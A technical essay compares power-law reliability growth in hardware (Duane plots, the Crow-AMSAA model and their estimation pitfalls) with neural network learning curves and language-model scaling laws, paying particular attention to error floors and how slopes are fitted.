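# Power-Law Reliability Growth in Hardware (Duane and Crow-AMSAA) Compared with Neural Learning Curves

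## Two straight lines on log-log paper

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find failures in testing, diagnose them and design them out. In 1964 J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric in Erie, Pennsylvania, published plots of failure rate against cumulative hours of testing for several machines under development. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. Ten years later Larry Crow, a statistician, developed a probability model from this line. The US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised the model, and defence programmes use it widely under the name Crow-AMSAA.

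Neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots, yield a similar line. Researchers train a network on a set of examples, measure how often it errs on examples outside that set, and repeat with more training examples. On log-log paper, the error rate also falls along a nearly straight line, and both fields call the result a learning curve. The shared name and shape are weak evidence that the same process is at work in both. But if it is, sixty years of engineering experience are relevant to how much more reliable additional data can make a neural network, and at what cost.

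### Failures, hours and fixes

A machine's failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of running (or per mile, for a vehicle) at a given moment. Its reciprocal is the mean time between failures, or MTBF, so a machine that fails 0.01 times an hour has an MTBF of 100 hours. The MTBF is an average, and if the failure rate stays constant, this machine has only about a 37 per cent chance of running for the next 100 hours without a failure.

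Engineers estimate a machine's failure rate by running it and counting failures. *Duane plots*, a page in the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example in which a 1,500-hour test produced eight failures, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. Duane plotted the cumulative failure rate, which is the number of failures so far divided by the test time so far. At the fourth failure the rate was 4/347, or 0.0115 an hour, a cumulative mean time between failures (MTBF) of 87 hours. By the eighth, 1,152 hours later, it had dropped to 0.0053 an hour, an MTBF of 187 hours.

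The machine improved because people kept changing it. Suppose the first failure, at 33 hours, was a leaking seal. If a mechanic fits an identical seal, the machine will leak as often as before. The Department of Defense handbook *Reliability Growth Management* (2011) calls this a repair. If an engineer discovers that the seal hardens in the heat and specifies another material, that is a fix. The leak is one failure mode, a distinct way of failing with its own rate of occurrence. A fix lowers that rate, though seldom to zero, and the fraction it removes is the fix effectiveness factor.

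American defence engineers use a cycle called test, analyse and fix, in which they run the system until it fails, find the cause, change the design and test again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review of defence practice, says the retest checks that the fix worked and that it did not introduce a new failure mode. The council also explains that the early rounds gain most because a failure mode with a high rate is likely to appear soon, and removing it greatly reduces the total failure rate. The remaining modes are rarer, so they take longer to appear and removing each one reduces the total less.

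Actual reliability therefore rises in steps, jumping at each fix and staying flat until the next. The flat stretches get longer as failures get rarer. In most programmes the steps are even less regular, because stopping the test at every failure is impractical. Testers make a repair, carry on, and put in the fix when it is ready, sometimes with many others at the end of a test phase. Duane's smooth line approximates this uneven growth.

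Measured reliability growth also depends on the test conditions. In the council's example, engineers test a system first in the cold, where they find and fix some failure modes, and then in the heat, where its reliability may drop even though the design now has fewer faults. A system's operational profile is the set of conditions it meets in real use and how often it meets each one. A failure rate measured in testing means little unless the test conditions resembled that profile.

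### How to read the line

An ordinary axis spaces numbers by their difference and a logarithmic axis by their ratio, so that the step from 10 to 100 hours is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Log-log paper has such a scale in both directions. Now take a power law, a relation of the form

y = k · x^(−a)

where k and a are constants. The logarithm of both sides gives

log y = log k − a · log x

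which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. The constant k sets the height of the line, and the exponent a sets its steepness. For the cumulative failure rate, the steepness is the growth slope, alpha. Many engineers plot the MTBF in place of the failure rate, and their line climbs with the same steepness.

NIST estimates a growth slope of 0.437 for its eight failures. Each doubling of test time therefore cuts the cumulative failure rate by roughly a quarter (2^(−0.437) ≈ 0.74). Going from 100,000 to 200,000 hours gives the same proportional reduction as going from 100 to 200, but takes a thousand times as many additional hours. The test time needed to halve the rate rises steeply as the slope falls, from four times the hours at a slope of 0.5 to ten times at 0.3 and about a thousand times at 0.1.

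NIST estimates the machine's MTBF at the end of the test as 333 hours, well above the cumulative 187 hours. The cumulative figure includes failures from the first weeks, when an earlier version of the machine was being tested.

A power law plots as a straight line on log-log paper. For as long as the law holds, each further tenfold improvement requires multiplying the total hours or data used so far by the same large factor. A quantity that shrinks exponentially, losing a fixed share of itself with each added hour, bends downwards more and more steeply, while a quantity with a floor beneath it flattens out. How long a power law holds has to be established in each case, and a straight line through eight points is not enough to establish it.

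### Duane's finding

Duane first described the pattern within General Electric in 1962, then published it in a four-page article in an aerospace engineering journal, *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring* (Duane, 1964). He claimed that several complex electromechanical and mechanical systems improved at "remarkably similar rates" during development. According to *Reliability Growth Models*, a chapter of a British reliability manual from SaRS, the evidence came from five types of system, including hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine. These systems were varied, but five types are a narrow base for a law. Duane proposed using the common pattern as a learning curve, with which a manager could monitor a programme, predict its progress and plan the testing.

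The phrase was familiar in the aircraft industry. In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each doubling of the number of aircraft built cut the labour per aircraft by the same fraction, which is also a power law. Hirschmann (1964) recommended the idea to business readers in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* a few months before Duane's paper. Duane applied the idea to how often a machine breaks rather than the cost of building it.

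The method is attractive because anyone with a log of hours and failures can use it. Hill, in *Do a Duane*, a 1976 article for Royal Navy engineers, plotted a prototype diesel generator this way. After 4,000 hours of testing, its mean time between defects had reached about 1,100 hours, and the last 1,500 hours had passed without a defect. Extending the line, Hill reckoned that reaching 5,000 hours between defects would take a total of 30,000 hours of testing and development. He admitted that the plot was optimistic because he had left out four defects whose causes nobody had remedied when they first occurred. His line therefore showed the growth the generator would have had if the team had fixed everything promptly. Hill also noted that the plot runs flat if the equipment doesn't improve and slopes downward if it deteriorates.

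### The neural learning curve

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's error on a set of examples with known answers, the training set. A large network can reach a low error on these examples by memorising them, so researchers estimate how well it will do on new examples by measuring its error on a held-out test set, which is not used in training.

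The neural learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. In an invented example, researchers train three networks from scratch to sort photographs and score them on the same test set. The network trained on 1,000 photographs gets 20 per cent of the test photographs wrong, the one trained on 10,000 gets 10 per cent wrong, and the one trained on 100,000 gets 5 per cent wrong. The error halves with each tenfold increase in data, so the three points lie on a straight line on log-log paper. The steepness of that line, the data exponent b, is 0.3.

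Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, carried out this procedure at the Chinese company Baidu on a scale that took roughly fifty years of processor time. They shuffled each data set, cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size (0.1 per cent of the whole, then 0.2, then 0.4 and so on), and searched at each size for the network that did best. One held-out set, with no overlap with any portion, served to score every network. They found power laws in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, with exponents that theory had not predicted. The straight stretch had ends, however. With very little data the networks were hardly better than guessing, and with enough data they expected the curve to level off at an error that no further data of the same kind would remove. That remainder is the error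 floor, c, and the usual formula includes it:

test error = a · n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of training examples and a is a constant.

Many researchers also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against the number of training steps on a fixed set of examples, which is a different curve and can have a different shape. Error plotted against the number of training examples often gives a straight line on log-log paper, but not always. Viering and Loog (2021) reviewed the literature in *The Shape of Learning Curves* and found a great variety of shapes, including cases in which more data made the learner worse.

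Viering and Loog also distinguish curves of human and industrial learning, which track repeated performance of the same task, from machine learning curves, which track performance on unseen data. Reliability growth looks industrial but is closer to machine learning, because each test hour exposes the machine to conditions it has not yet survived, and each failure is counted before the design is fixed. In hardware, though, engineers use the same test hours to measure the machine and to learn how to improve it, while a neural experiment keeps training and evaluation strictly separate. A neural experimenter can also average results over several training sets of the same size, whereas a development programme happens only once.

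### A correspondence to test

The pairings below are a hypothesis about how to translate one procedure into the other. The right-hand column gives what would have to be true for each pairing to hold.

| Reliability growth | Neural learning curve | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Test hours | Training examples | Both sample the conditions of real use at random |
| Failure rate | Test error | Both measure how often the present version goes wrong |
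| Failure mode | A kind of input that the network gets wrong | Network errors come in separate kinds, each with its own frequency |
| Fixing the design | Retraining on more examples | Both remove the faults found and leave the rest alone |
| Growth slope, alpha | Data exponent, b | The same cause sets the steepness of both |

Some rows match less closely than others. Duane's cumulative failure rate averages over every past version of the machine, whereas test error belongs to one network, so test error is closer to the current failure rate. Fixing a machine and retraining a network are harder to equate, because an engineer changes one part for a known reason, while retraining from scratch replaces every parameter at once.

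Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, gives reasons both to take the translation seriously and to distrust it. He treats learning as the gradual mastering of situations that occur with different frequencies, and reports that a formula first derived for debugging, assembly and repair work reappeared independently in the theory of neural networks. But he also shows that three distinct mechanisms produce power-law curves of the same shape, and concludes that nobody can infer the structure of a learning system from its curve. His own model treats each situation as either mastered or not, and he concedes that it cannot represent generalisation, the ability to apply what was learned to new cases, which is what a neural test set measures.

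The first question is whether the two curves come from the same kind of process. The answer has to come from the mechanisms, because the curves' shapes can't settle it. The second question is about ultra-high reliability, meaning failure rates near one in a billion per hour, the level that civil aviation sets for catastrophic failure conditions. The machine in NIST's example had a failure rate of about 0.003 per hour at the end of the test. If it kept to its line, with a slope of 0.437, it would need about 10^18 hours of testing, more than a hundred trillion years, to reach one in a billion. Aircraft designers still work to that standard. What did hardware need, besides more hours on the same line, to reach that level, and does anything comparable exist for neural networks?

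## Duane's line and Crow's statistical model

Duane's line shows the cumulative failure rate, but an engineer deciding whether a machine is ready for use needs its current failure rate. If the cumulative rate follows a straight line on a log-log plot, the current rate is easy to calculate from that line.

### From the cumulative rate to the current rate

Let N(t) be the number of failures in the first t hours of testing. The cumulative failure rate is C(t) = N(t)/t, and Duane's line is

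C(t) = λ · t^(−α)

where α (alpha) is the growth slope and λ (lambda) is the height of the line at one hour. Multiplying both sides by t gives the count of failures:

N(t) = λ · t^(1−α)

The current failure rate is the speed at which this count grows, which is its derivative:

current rate = (1 − α) · λ · t^(−α) = (1 − α) · C(t)

The current rate is therefore a fixed fraction of the cumulative rate, and the current MTBF is the cumulative MTBF divided by 1 − α. When the slope α is 0.5, the current MTBF is twice the cumulative MTBF. On log-log paper, the current MTBF is a line above the cumulative one and parallel to it, as ReliaWiki's *Duane Model* explains. For the machine with eight failures in 1,500 hours and a slope of 0.437, the cumulative MTBF is 187 hours, and dividing it by 0.563 gives a current MTBF of 333 hours.

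The slope matters even to an engineer who is not forecasting, because it is needed to calculate current MTBF from cumulative MTBF. A cumulative MTBF of 100 hours corresponds to a current MTBF of 143 hours at a slope of 0.3 and 200 hours at a slope of 0.5.

### Which slope to expect

Duane held that engineers could use 0.5 for every system, because it was the most common value in his data. The Department of Defense now calls this unrealistic, and its handbook gives the later record:

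| Type of system | Mean slope | Median slope | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot systems (missiles) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.64 |
| Systems measured by time or distance | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 to 0.53 |

The mean of .046 for missiles is a misprint, since it lies far below the lowest value in the handbook's range for them. Each missile fires only once, so reliability growth is measured over firings instead of hours. For industrial reliability tests, NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* gives typical slopes of 0.3 to 0.6.

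So a slope of 0.5 is near the top of the range for machines that run for hours or miles. Duane's model doesn't predict the slope of a new machine, as ReliaWiki notes, so planners borrow a value from similar machines.

An example shows how much depends on the borrowed value. The Department of Defense's planning formula starts from a first test phase of length t₁ in which the machine averages an MTBF of M₁. After that phase the planned MTBF is

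M(t) = M₁ · (t/t₁)^α / (1 − α)

Suppose a machine averages 50 hours between failures over a first phase of 200 hours, and the customer requires 200 hours between failures. With Duane's slope of 0.5, the plan calls for 800 hours of testing in total. With the historical average of 0.34, it calls for about 3,500 hours. The historical range runs from 0.23, which would require about 26,600 hours, to 0.53, which would require about 660. A manager who planned for a slope of 0.5 and got 0.34 would run out of test time with the machine well short of its target.

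The formula is also easy to abuse. It depends on test time only through the ratio of t to t₁, so cutting the planned first phase from 200 hours to 100 also halves the total test time. The Department of Defense warns planners against choosing a first phase too short for engineers to have fixed anything by its end. The formula also sets no upper limit on MTBF, so the handbook advises checking the target against the growth potential, the highest MTBF that fixing every correctable failure mode could achieve.

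### Crow's random failures

Duane's line gives the number of failures as an exact function of test hours, but two identical machines in identical test programmes would fail at different times and give different lines. Larry Crow modelled the failures as random events, so that an engineer can estimate how far chance alone could have moved the line.

The standard model for random failures is the Poisson process. If a machine fails at a constant rate of r per hour, independently of when it failed before, the number of failures in t hours varies around an average of r · t. The typical variation is the square root of that average, so a test that produces nine failures on average will often produce six or twelve. Crow kept the randomness and let the rate change with test time:

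failure rate at time t = λ · β · t^(β−1)

average number of failures by time t = λ · t^β

With β = 1 − α, the second formula is the same as Duane's failure count, except that it describes an average over many possible programmes. A β below 1 means that the machine's reliability is improving, a β of 1 that it is not changing, and a β above 1 that it is getting worse. β is also the ratio of the cumulative MTBF to the current MTBF.

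The failure rate actually falls in steps, and the Department of Defense derives this smooth curve by drawing a power law through them. Its handbook restricts the tracking version of the model to a single test phase and warns that it won't fit if a batch of fixes makes reliability jump.

The formula for the rate has the same form as the failure rate of a part whose lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a common model of wear and early breakage. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, part of the manual for a reliability software package, cautions that the statistical procedures for that distribution don't apply here. In Crow's model, t is the test time that a changing design has accumulated, whereas in the Weibull distribution it is the age of one part. If the engineers freeze the design at the end of the test, the failure rate stays at its last value.

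### Estimating the slope

Suppose a test ends at time T after F failures, at times X₁, X₂ and so on up to X_F. Crow estimated λ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed failure times most probable. Under the model, the logarithm of that probability is

F · ln λ + F · ln β + (β − 1) · Σ ln Xᵢ − λ · T^β

where Σ means a sum over all the failures. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ · T^β = F, so the model's average number of failures must equal the number observed. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero and substituting this result gives

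β = F / Σ ln(T/Xᵢ)

λ = F / T^β

The estimate of β depends on how early the failures came. A failure in the last hour adds almost nothing to the sum, because T/Xᵢ is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, while a failure in the first few hours adds a lot. If the failures are spread evenly over the test, the terms average about 1, and so β is about 1. If the failures are concentrated early in the test, the sum is larger and β falls below 1, which indicates reliability growth.

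Substituting these estimates into the rate formula gives a simple result for the end of the test:

current rate = β · F/T

F/T is the usual estimate of a machine's failure rate when that rate is constant. Crow's method multiplies F/T by β to allow for the improvement. The maximum-likelihood estimate of β is too high on average by a factor of F/(F − 1), so it understates the growth. NIST removes this bias by using F − 1 in place of F in the formula for β.

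In 1977 Crow also published a table of multipliers that turn the estimated MTBF into the lower and upper ends of a confidence interval for the true MTBF. The multipliers depend on the number of failures and the chosen level of confidence, not on the test hours. NIST gives an approximate formula for the interval and applies it to a 1,500-hour test with ten failures. The estimated slope is 0.52 and the estimated final MTBF is 310 hours, with an 80 per cent interval from 158 to 549 hours. The upper end is more than three times the lower, even assuming that the power law is true.

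Crow's method checks that assumption with the Cramér–von Mises test. If the model is right, the values of (Xᵢ/T)^β should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the i-th near (2i − 1)/(2F). The test statistic is the sum of the squared differences between these actual and expected values, plus 1/(12F), calculated with the bias-corrected β. A large value means that the power law fits badly. For 27 failures, the largest acceptable value at the usual 5 per cent significance level is about 0.218, according to the table that ReliaSoft reproduces.

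### A worked example with a mistake in it

The Department of Defense illustrates the method with two prototypes tested at the same time while engineers changed the design. Each failure time is the sum of the hours both machines had run. The fifth failure, for instance, happened when one prototype had run 20.5 hours and the other 0.9, so its failure time is 21.4 hours. The test ended at T = 300 hours.

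The table lists 27 failures. Fifteen came in the first 100 joint hours, nine in the second 100 and three in the last 100, so the machine seems to have improved. The 27 values of ln(300/Xᵢ) add up to 37.69, and the estimates follow:

β = 27/37.69 = 0.716

λ = 27/300^0.716 = 0.454

current rate = 0.716 × 27/300 = 0.0645 failures an hour

The growth slope is 0.284 and the final MTBF is 15.5 hours. An engineer who assumed a constant failure rate would divide 300 hours by 27 failures and get an MTBF of 11.1 hours.

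The handbook prints different results beside the table. It gives β as 0.826 and the final MTBF as 8.07 hours, and the accompanying text refers to 45 failures. These figures don't match the 27 failures in the table, but they are consistent with one another, since 0.826 × 45/300 is 0.124 failures an hour, whose reciprocal is 8.07 hours.

| | 27 failures listed | 45 failures, results printed |
|---|---|---|
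| β | 0.716 | 0.826 |
| Growth slope, α | 0.284 | 0.174 |
| Final failure rate, per hour | 0.0645 | 0.124 |
| Final MTBF, hours | 15.5 | 8.07 |
| MTBF assuming a constant rate, hours | 11.1 | 6.7 |
| 90 per cent interval for the final MTBF, hours | 9.9 to 25.7 | 5.7 to 11.9 |
| Cramér–von Mises statistic | 0.091 | 0.0915 |

The interval in the left-hand column comes from NIST's approximate formula, which also reproduces the printed interval for 45 failures to within about 0.1 hours. It is odd that two different records have nearly identical fit statistics. This may be a coincidence, or the handbook may have mixed results from two versions of the example.

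Both statistics are far below 0.218, so the power law passes the test. This is only weak evidence for the model, because a test on 27 failures would miss many departures from it. For example, the fitted curve predicts about seven failures in the last 100 hours, but only three occurred.

The evidence that the machine improved at all is also moderate. The handbook describes a test for a constant failure rate, which compares twice the sum of the logarithms with a chi-square distribution. Here the statistic is 75.4, and a machine that never improved would produce a value at least this high about three times in a hundred. However, the 90 per cent interval for the final MTBF includes 11.1 hours, the estimate that assumes no improvement. After 27 failures, a statistician could be fairly confident that the machine had improved but still not know whether its MTBF was 10 hours or 25.

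### The same failures, two slopes

Engineers often fit a straight line to the points on a Duane plot instead of using maximum likelihood, and the two methods can give very different answers. The handbook contains a second example, which Crow used in 2004, with 56 failures in 400 hours. Maximum likelihood gives a β of 0.927, a growth slope of only 0.07 and a final MTBF of 7.7 hours. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling* (2022), the NASA engineer Harry Jones fitted Duane's line to the same failures and got a slope of 0.283, which implies a final MTBF of about 12 hours.

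The first few failures cause the disagreement. The first came after 0.7 hours, so the cumulative rate at that point was 1.43 failures an hour, ten times the cumulative rate at the end. On a logarithmic axis, 0.7 to 7 hours takes up as much space as 40 to 400 hours, so the two earliest failures lie far to the left and tilt the whole line. Yet a point based on one failure is much less reliable than one based on fifty.

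Dwyer recalls that in 1968 E. O. Codier told engineers drawing Duane's line to give the later points more weight because they contain more information. British practice, according to SaRS, is to start the plot after some nominal time, often 100 hours, while still counting every failure from the beginning. Both rules reduce the influence of the first few failures, but neither provides a measure of uncertainty.

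The maximum-likelihood slope of 0.07 is hardly evidence of growth either. The Department of Defense's chi-square statistic is 120.8, which a machine with no growth would exceed more than a quarter of the time, so the test doesn't support the department's description of the slope as significantly different from zero.

### How early failures can imitate growth

A falling line on a Duane plot does not require a steadily improving machine. Suppose a new machine suffers a burst of N₀ failures in its first hours, from assembly mistakes and design oversights, and after that fails at a constant rate c. Ignoring the short burst period, its cumulative rate is

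C(t) = N₀/t + c

The first term shrinks because the same N₀ failures are divided by a growing number of hours. Without any later failures, the cumulative rate would fall with a slope of exactly 1, even if nobody had improved anything since the burst ended. The constant c slows the fall, and on a short plot the curve can look like a straight line with a moderate slope.

This is Jones's main objection in *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*. In his example, a machine has ten failures by time 6 and also fails at a constant rate of 0.5 per unit of time. A power law fitted to its cumulative failure rate has a slope of 0.50, the value Duane thought universal. By time 40 the cumulative rate is about 0.76. Duane's rule would put the current rate at half that, 0.38 and falling, but the true rate has been 0.5 since time 6.

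Jones thinks most reliability growth data come from this pattern of a short burst followed by a long, flat stretch. He collected 14 sets of failure times, nearly all from military handbooks, and found that the cumulative failure rate fell in ten of them. He subtracted the final cumulative rate, as an estimate of c, from each of the ten and fitted a power law to what remained. In nine sets the slope was between 0.93 and 1.18, close to the value of 1 that a burst would produce.

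The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Jones decided whether a set showed growth by comparing the cumulative failure rate at the first recorded failure with the rate at the last. For a machine with a constant failure rate, the first failure comes sooner than the average interval about 63 per cent of the time, and the cumulative rate then starts high and comes down. About nine of 14 machines with no growth would therefore appear to show it, and Jones found ten. He says he would expect his pattern where engineers remove failure modes, but not where a test only measures the failure rate. Ten of his sets come from a handbook on test methods in general, and he doesn't separate the two kinds of test.

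Two of the sets also appear to come from the same data. Jones lists two records of 27 failures, both from the page of the Department of Defense handbook with the two prototypes. Their initial rates, 0.385 and 5.556 failures an hour, equal 1/2.6 and 5/0.9. He seems to have treated the prototypes' separate clocks as separate records but kept the joint count of failures, so the second prototype's record begins with five failures in 0.9 hours, although that prototype had failed only once by then.

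The subtraction causes a more general problem, because it raises the slope by itself. Take a machine whose cumulative rate follows Duane's line exactly, with a slope α and no constant rate underneath. Subtracting the rate at the end of the test, C(T), from every point leaves a curve that must reach zero at T. On log-log paper its steepness at time t is

α / (1 − (t/T)^α)

For a true slope of 0.3, this is 0.40 after 1 per cent of the test, 0.60 after 10 per cent, 0.88 after 25 per cent and 1.6 after 50 per cent. Jones fitted his power laws to at most the first 15 failures. The same procedure, applied to this ideal machine, gives a slope of about 0.8 instead of the true 0.3 if the test recorded 19 failures, and about 0.5 if it recorded 56. Much of the clustering around 1 in his shorter records could therefore come from the method. But he obtained 0.99 for the longest record, the 56 failures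 from Crow's example, and the subtraction can't fully explain a slope that steep.

Jones acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the constant. Using only the first five failures of the same record, he obtained a slope of 0.55 with no constant, 0.71 with a constant of 0.11 and 1.23 with a constant of 0.22. He then chose 0.1965 as the best estimate because it gave a slope of 0.998. This assumes the slope of 1 that the data were supposed to demonstrate. The actual cumulative rate at the end of the test was 0.14.

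### Why the rate stops falling

The handbook provides better evidence than the shape of the curve, because it labels each of the 56 failures by what the engineers did about it. Fourteen failures came from modes that they fixed during the test, 32 from modes whose fixes they postponed until after the test, and ten from modes that they did not intend to fix. Three-quarters of the failures thus came from modes that the engineers did not fix during the test.

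| | First 200 hours | Last 200 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Failures from modes fixed during the test | 12 | 2 |
| Failures from modes left alone during the test | 17 | 25 |

The modes that received fixes account for all of the improvement. Crow's estimator gives a slope of 0.49 when applied only to the 14 failures from those modes. That estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and it depends on how the failures were labeled. The Department of Defense warns that if engineers fix the modes that appear early and postpone those that appear late, the failures in the fixed group will tend to be early ones whether or not the fixes work. Still, the split suggests that the total failure rate hardly fell during the flat stretch in this record because most of it came from modes the engineers did not fix.

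The power law cannot represent such a remainder, because its failure rate falls towards zero as testing continues, while the untouched modes go on failing at the same rate. The handbook notes the contradiction but considers it harmless when the untouched part is small. In Crow's example, the untouched modes produced 42 failures in 400 hours, or 0.105 an hour, out of an estimated total rate of 0.130 at the end of the test. More testing without fixing those modes would not have brought the rate much below 0.1.

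Jones's alternative adds the missing constant:

C(t) = a · t^(−b) + c

Here b corresponds to Duane's α, and c is the failure rate that engineers leave uncorrected. If they stop making fixes at time t_d, the failure rate stays constant at c + d, where d is the value of a · t^(−b) at t_d and comes from failure modes they could have corrected but didn't. Apart from the cut-off, this is the formula Hestness and colleagues used for neural networks, where c is the error floor. In hardware the floor has an identifiable origin, since engineers leave a failure mode uncorrected because of the cost of a fix or because they cannot find one. A later decision to make a fix can lower the floor, as happened with the postponed fixes in Crow's example. The handbook projected that installing those fixes would immediately raise the MTBF from 7.7 to 10.8 hours.

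The extra constant makes the curve's constants harder to estimate, because few development tests record more than a few dozen failures, and many combinations of a, b and c fit so few points almost equally well. A steep power law that levels off at a floor can look the same as a shallow power law with no floor. Distinguishing them requires a much longer test or a record of which failure modes the engineers fixed.

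### What engineers can use the model for

The National Research Council's panel valued the power-law model's simplicity, which makes estimates, confidence intervals and tests of fit easy to compute, but raised two theoretical objections. The model assumes that reliability grows throughout testing, even when nobody changes the design. It also assumes that growth follows the same smooth curve from one test phase to the next, although reliability jumps between phases. The panel considered Sen and Bhattacharyya's 1993 model more plausible. That model keeps Duane's overall pattern but lets reliability rise only when the design changes.

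The curve is also impossible at its start, because the failure rate λ · β · t^(β−1) grows without limit as t approaches zero. Planners avoid this by assuming a constant MTBF over the first phase, as in the planning formula, but the plan is then sensitive to the length they choose for that phase.

Apart from the mathematics, the panel doubted that test time is the right quantity for the horizontal axis, because hours on test often predict reliability poorly. The model counts an hour in a quiet laboratory the same as an hour in rough terrain.

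The panel nevertheless accepted two uses of growth models, planning and tracking. Before development starts, so little is known about a system that no method is clearly better, and a power law is a reasonable way to budget test hours if the planner takes β from similar systems that have already been tested. The panel could not establish whether programmes commonly do this. In tracking, engineers combine the results of several tests to estimate the system's current reliability. The panel thought this appropriate if they check the model's assumptions first. It suspected that many programmes use the model only to draw a curve through the points, which ordinary regression would probably do just as well.

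The panel did not, however, support using these models to predict when a system will reach a required reliability, or how reliable it will be at a later date, unless someone first validates them comprehensively. It expected that such validation would regularly show them unable to predict "past the very near future". The panel also reported that, in recent years, it had been all too common for a defence system's first test to produce far more failures than its planned curve allowed for, in some cases more than the curve allowed for the entire programme.

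The panel's judgement is directly relevant to the estimate that the machine with eight failures would need 10^18 hours to reach one failure in a billion hours. That estimate extrapolates from 1,500 hours of data by a factor of nearly 10^15 and assumes that every remaining failure mode gets a fix.

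## How neural error falls with training data

The slope of a neural learning curve, like a hardware growth slope, depends on how researchers measure it. In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, it depended on how large a network they trained at each data size and on what they counted as an error.

### One network for each amount of data

A network of fixed size stops improving when it runs out of capacity. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off after about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. The team therefore included larger networks in its search as the data grew. For each tenfold increase in data, the best word-prediction network grew about fivefold and the best image network almost fourfold.

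In the translation experiment, two networks of fixed size followed the formula error = a · n^(−b) + c, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30, and each levelled off at its own c. The curve joining the best network at each data size kept falling for longer, but its exponent was only about 0.128. The lower exponent may come partly from fitting this curve as a plain power law with no floor.

In the image experiments, networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. They did no better than random guessing with fewer than about 25 training photographs per class, so the learning curve begins at about that point. With enough data, the error should level off at a floor, because some inputs are ambiguous and some test labels are wrong. If 1 per cent of the test photographs are mislabelled, even a perfect network will have an error of 1 per cent. Hestness and colleagues reached a floor only on toy problems.

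Statistical theory suggested exponents of 0.5 or 1. The error in an estimate of how often a coin lands heads, for example, falls with an exponent of 0.5. The measured exponents were smaller, at about 0.31 for image classification, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.128 for translation. Language models, which predict the next piece of a text, had exponents of 0.066 to 0.070 for words and 0.094 for characters. Changes in design moved a curve up or down without changing its slope. A different training algorithm lowered the character curve by about 5 per cent, which at that slope has the same effect as training on about 1.7 times as much text.

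These lines are straight partly because of how the team tuned its networks. When large networks had errors above the trend, the team blamed poor training settings and searched harder for better ones, which usually closed much of the gap. That is reasonable for a curve meant to show the lowest attainable error, but points already on the line got no extra search. Outside translation, the team also seems to have used the same held-out set to pick the best network and to score it, which makes the error at every point look slightly too low.

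### Language models at larger scale

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended the experiment to Transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots. They varied the training set from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

They plotted cross-entropy loss instead of an error rate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 1/8, the loss on that token is 2.08, in units called nats. For networks limited only by the amount of text, Kaplan and colleagues found

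loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / n)^0.095

so each doubling of the text lowers the loss by about 6 per cent. The formula has no floor. They saw no flattening in their range, although they expected it eventually. They also found that more text brings diminishing returns unless the network grows too. A network eight times as large needs about five times the text.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor back. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

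loss = c + A/N^p + B/n^b

where N is the number of parameters, A and B are constants, and p is the exponent for network size. Here c stands for the loss of an ideal predictor, which still could not foresee every word. Their main practical conclusion was that developers should increase network size and text in equal proportion. The last term covers more than the amount of data, because training on more tokens also means taking more training steps.

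Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated a data exponent of 0.285 and a floor of 1.69 nats. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart, fitted the same formula and found an exponent of 0.366 and a floor of 1.82 nats. A lead researcher on the original paper confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 11 times as much text at the original exponent and less than 7 times as much at the corrected one.

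### The floor changes the slope

A curve with a floor bends on log-log paper. Its visible slope, the steepness that a ruler would measure at one point, is

b · (1 − c/error)

When the error is twice the floor, the visible slope is half the exponent b. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. They trained small, two-layer Transformers on web text and, with the floor included, measured data exponents of about 0.5. A power law with a floor fitted their data curves with a mean squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than that of an exponential curve.

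The same correction largely reconciles the two well-known results for language models. At about 4 billion tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 2.45 nats and a slope of 0.095. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted formula, for a network so large that its size no longer matters, gives 2.44 nats and a visible slope of 0.095. Some of this agreement must be luck, because the two teams used different text and tokenized it differently. But the match shows that exponents of 0.095 and 0.366 can describe nearly the same stretch of curve.

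At 10 trillion tokens, the formula without a floor gives a loss of 1.17 nats, and the formula with a floor gives 1.85. The formula without a floor drops below the other's floor at about 100 billion tokens, only four times the largest training set that Kaplan and colleagues used.

Fitting b and c together is as hard here as it was with Jones's version of the hardware curve. *Skaling* (2026) describes the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula as only weakly identified, because the other constants can change to compensate for it. The paper instead compares pairs of training runs in which one run used at least as much computation and data as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the floor, so the exponents can be fitted without it. This removed most of the formula's extrapolation errors.

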